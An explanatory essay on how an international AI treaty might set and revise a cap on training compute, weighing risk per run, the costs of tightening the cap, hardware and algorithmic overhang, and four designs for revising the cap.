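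Safety rules for other technologies also tend to limit the risk of each unit and leave the number of units open. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of treaty proposals, cites the American goal for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. A hundred reactors at exactly that rate would together have a 1% chance of an accident each year, and a thousand would have almost 10%. Lifland and colleagues suggest a far looser risk cap of 1% per company per month. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that this adds up to about 11% in a year for one company. For five independent companies it would be 45%.

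The calculation is less convincing for AI models than for reactors, because the runs aren't really independent. Developers use similar methods, so their models may well share the same dangers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that models at the cap are dangerous in some way nobody has noticed, with a risk of one in 1,000 per run, and a 99% chance that they are harmless. The average risk is then one in 100,000, as in the first row of the table. But the chance of a catastrophe rises only from 0.6% with 1,000 runs to 1% with 13,800, because if the danger is real, the first 1,000 runs will probably reveal it.

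Someone who wants to misuse a model can download one of the many published models trained with more than 10^24 operations instead of training their own. Another training run at the cap therefore adds much less risk than it would if such models were secret.

A government could also weigh the harm and benefit of each run instead of limiting total risk. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it has an expected harm of $10 million, more than ten times what a run at the cap costs today. That harm would have been as much a reason to ban the first run as the ten-thousandth. At one in a billion, the expected harm is $10,000, and most runs are probably worth having however many there are. So cheaper chips alone justify a lower cap mainly when the risk comes from individual developers' carelessness or malice, published models don't already create that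 risk, and the government wants to keep total risk below a fixed level.

### The costs of a stricter cap

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) argued that an indefinite pause would need ever stronger controls. Based on estimates of the human brain's computing power, he thought 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, and that much computing already cost only about $1 million. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, further progress could cancel the increase within about ten years.

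Algorithms were improving even faster, often through small experiments and freely published ideas. To stop this progress, governments would have to police what people normally regard as free speech. A country that left the agreement could also become enormously rich, much as tax havens profit from other countries' higher taxes. Matthew Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, which might do damage that outlasted the pause.

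One commenter replied that governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Matthew Barnett had allowed for this in his essay and considered either outcome an objection to the pause. Another commenter pointed out that governments could keep restricting dangerous systems while allowing safe ones, just as a ban on nuclear tests doesn't prevent anyone from building better power plants. Barnett had no objection to such rules if anyone knew how to write them.

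Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers a similar worry about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project suggests further controls on consumer chips if production seems likely to roughly double. Governments could then limit the number of chips through tradable permits, or require makers to redesign chips so that they can't train AI. This might work for a plan concerned with large amounts of hardware. It would be much harder under a cap that fell by a factor of three a year, because the matching limit on cluster size would cover gaming computers within four years.

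Peter Barnett agrees with much of the mechanism. He expects that compute restrictions would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and he thinks governments need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Matthew Barnett's argument is therefore strongest against a cap that keeps falling for decades while research continues freely, and much weaker against one that lasts ten years or falls slowly because research has slowed.

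Much of the harm from each reduction would fall on researchers and small firms. A university laboratory that planned a run of 5 × 10^23 operations, for about $415,000, could no longer do it once the cap fell by a factor of three. The leading companies would lose runs of that size too, but they could still sell access to their old models. A single small reduction would ban little research into algorithms. Peter Barnett found that doubling a cap would have a relatively small effect on how many past innovations fit under it, and the same holds for halving it. Repeated reductions would ban more. After five annual threefold reductions, the cap would be 4.1 × 10^21 operations, and at least ten of the 36 innovations he studied each took more than twice that much compute in total.

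Delay also harms people who might benefit from advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, so someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay.

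It is less clear whether a cap that keeps tightening would lose public support. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord says in the 2026 podcast *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a moratorium might provoke a backlash, but it might also come to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and get easier to maintain. Matthew Barnett gave examples of restrictions that outlasted their original purpose, such as Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which the government planned for three months. None of his examples required people to give up a little more every year.

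Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* cites the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a regulator that prevented accidents by stopping power plants from being built. The example is exaggerated, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and many plants opened after the Commission was founded in 1975. But strict safety rules did help make nuclear power expensive, and they have been in place for half a century.

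Legislators may find a falling cap easier to defend if it exactly offsets algorithmic progress, so that the best legal model never gets worse. Opponents would have a much better case against a cap that fell faster.

### Chips and ideas that accumulate

While a cap stops large training runs, companies can keep building data centres and looking for better algorithms, so the overhang grows. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this overhang by how many orders of magnitude the leading companies could quickly add to their training runs. A cap of 10^24 would start with an overhang of at least two orders of magnitude, because the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26.

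A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated how much the potential of the largest training run would grow during a three-year pause. The commenter assumed a 64-fold improvement in hardware, a 64-fold improvement in algorithms, and spending that doubled every year. Together these multiply the run's potential by about 32,000. The hardware figure comes from comparing two gaming cards and is far too high as a measure of computing per dollar. If hardware price-performance grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.49 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of three, with spending still doubling, the total is about 500 to 700, which is still a very large jump.

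Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the same objection to Plan A, which would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while countries kept adding chips. Total compute would grow 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast as without the extra chips if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040, so a year of progress could take less than a day. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion.

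These numbers depend heavily on how much compute speeds up research. In Gan's models, four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research. A 100-fold increase would then make progress 10 times as fast instead of 25 times, and a 10,000-fold increase would make it 100 times as fast instead of 600 times. More compute would still speed up progress, but a country that discovered a violation would have days or weeks to respond instead of hours.

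More chips also make an agreement harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding compute. The weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed at the start, but only 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster to deter them, and after about 19 months in the main example, the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. Gan chose the model's values for illustration, so the results don't predict how long a real treaty would last.

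AI Impacts replies that an overhang matters only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if developers can then catch up to where they would have been without the cap. They probably couldn't catch up completely. A training run of 10^28 operations goes better if a company has already done one of 10^27, and better models bring in money, staff and tools that help build the next one.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure. A pause would leave less time for safety work than no pause only if companies used up the overhang within months. Commenters answered that chip makers would still have customers who play games or run existing models. One thought that a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the problem. The commenters' answer is convincing for MIRI's cap, because people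 could keep using old models, and demand for AI services has already pushed up the price of renting chips in 2026. To prevent the overhang, a treaty would also have to limit chip production, as MIRI's draft allows.

Ord suggests limiting the equipment for making chips, which only a handful of companies produce. Forethought leans towards holding hardware constant at first and letting software improve slowly. If this turned out badly, governments could still build more data centres, whereas destroying data centres and chip factories would be very hard once the economy relied on them. But better software may be less safe than more hardware, for example if it makes a model's reasoning impossible for people to read. Algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

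Raising the cap gradually would reduce the jump in training compute when the cap ends. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 operations would take 15 years if governments raised the cap by 58% a year, and a little over six if they tripled it every year. Developers and regulators could study each new generation of models before the next one arrived. This wouldn't help if the agreement collapsed, because governments would no longer control the cap.

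Lowering a cap over time makes the possible jump in training compute larger when the cap ends. Suppose a cap ends after five years and the leading companies can then train with 10^28 operations. If the cap has stayed at 10^24, the largest run grows 10,000-fold. If it has fallen from there by a factor of three each year, the largest run grows 2.4-million-fold. The new models would be as strong as after a fixed cap, unless the falling cap had sped up or slowed down research. But society would have had no experience with the models in between, and defenders would have weaker legal models. The benefit is that nobody would have legally trained those intermediate models, which matters a good deal if some of them are dangerous.

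### Four ways to revise a cap

| Design | Who decides | If they can't agree | Error that is harder to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Negotiators, once | The cap keeps falling as planned | Lowering it too slowly |
| Periodic review | Member governments, with expert advice | The cap stays where it is | Leaving it too high |
| Trigger tied to measured efficiency | A technical body, using an agreed formula | The last measurement stays in force | Measuring too little progress |
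| Fixed cap with an end date | Negotiators, then the governments that could renew it | The cap ends | Ending it too early |

Under all four designs, a cap set too high is generally harder to correct than one set too low. Peter Barnett explains that developers usually keep many copies of a model on different chips during training, and that the parameters of the largest published models take up only about one terabyte. Nobody can yet prove to another country that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. If a cap is too low, governments can raise it the following year, but they couldn't recover the lost research, and if Matthew Barnett is right, the powers used to enforce the cap might outlast it.

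A fixed schedule for lowering the cap gives developers certainty and avoids annual negotiations. But negotiators have to choose the rate in advance, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. If the cap fell so fast that governments could no longer enforce it, they might abandon the treaty instead of correcting the schedule.

Periodic reviews let governments use what they have learned. Heim and Koessler recommend checking a threshold at least every couple of months, and more often if progress speeds up. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement among 166 experts that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Outside experts could publish a recommended cap before each review, so that governments would have to explain any decision to reject it. But if any member can block a reduction, as in MIRI's draft, the cap effectively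 gets looser while members argue. Negotiators could instead have the cap fall at a modest rate unless members agree to hold it, so that a country's refusal to cooperate would lead to a stricter cap.

A trigger would lower the cap when researchers measured better algorithms. The technical body could choose a set of tests, record the score of the best model trained at the cap when the treaty begins, and then look for smaller runs that reach the same score. If a run reached it with 4 × 10^23 operations, that would become the new cap. Developers would have a strong reason to hide such a run, because reporting it would lower the limit for everyone. The cap could also fall only after someone had trained the more efficient model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favours using tests to recalibrate a compute threshold, but with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.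 It does not specify how an expert panel would choose the new number.

A fixed cap with an end date is easiest to agree on, since members don't have to commit to future reductions. An early end date can also limit what a secret violation achieves. In Gan's model, if the pause ends before the weaker country could catch up, that country can narrow the gap by secretly resuming but can't overtake its rival during the pause. However, companies would build data centres in time for the end date, and if governments couldn't agree on a renewal, the whole overhang would become available at once. Ord prefers a moratorium that lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. A treaty could combine the two by requiring a vote on the end date and, if the vote fails, raising the cap in small steps over several years.
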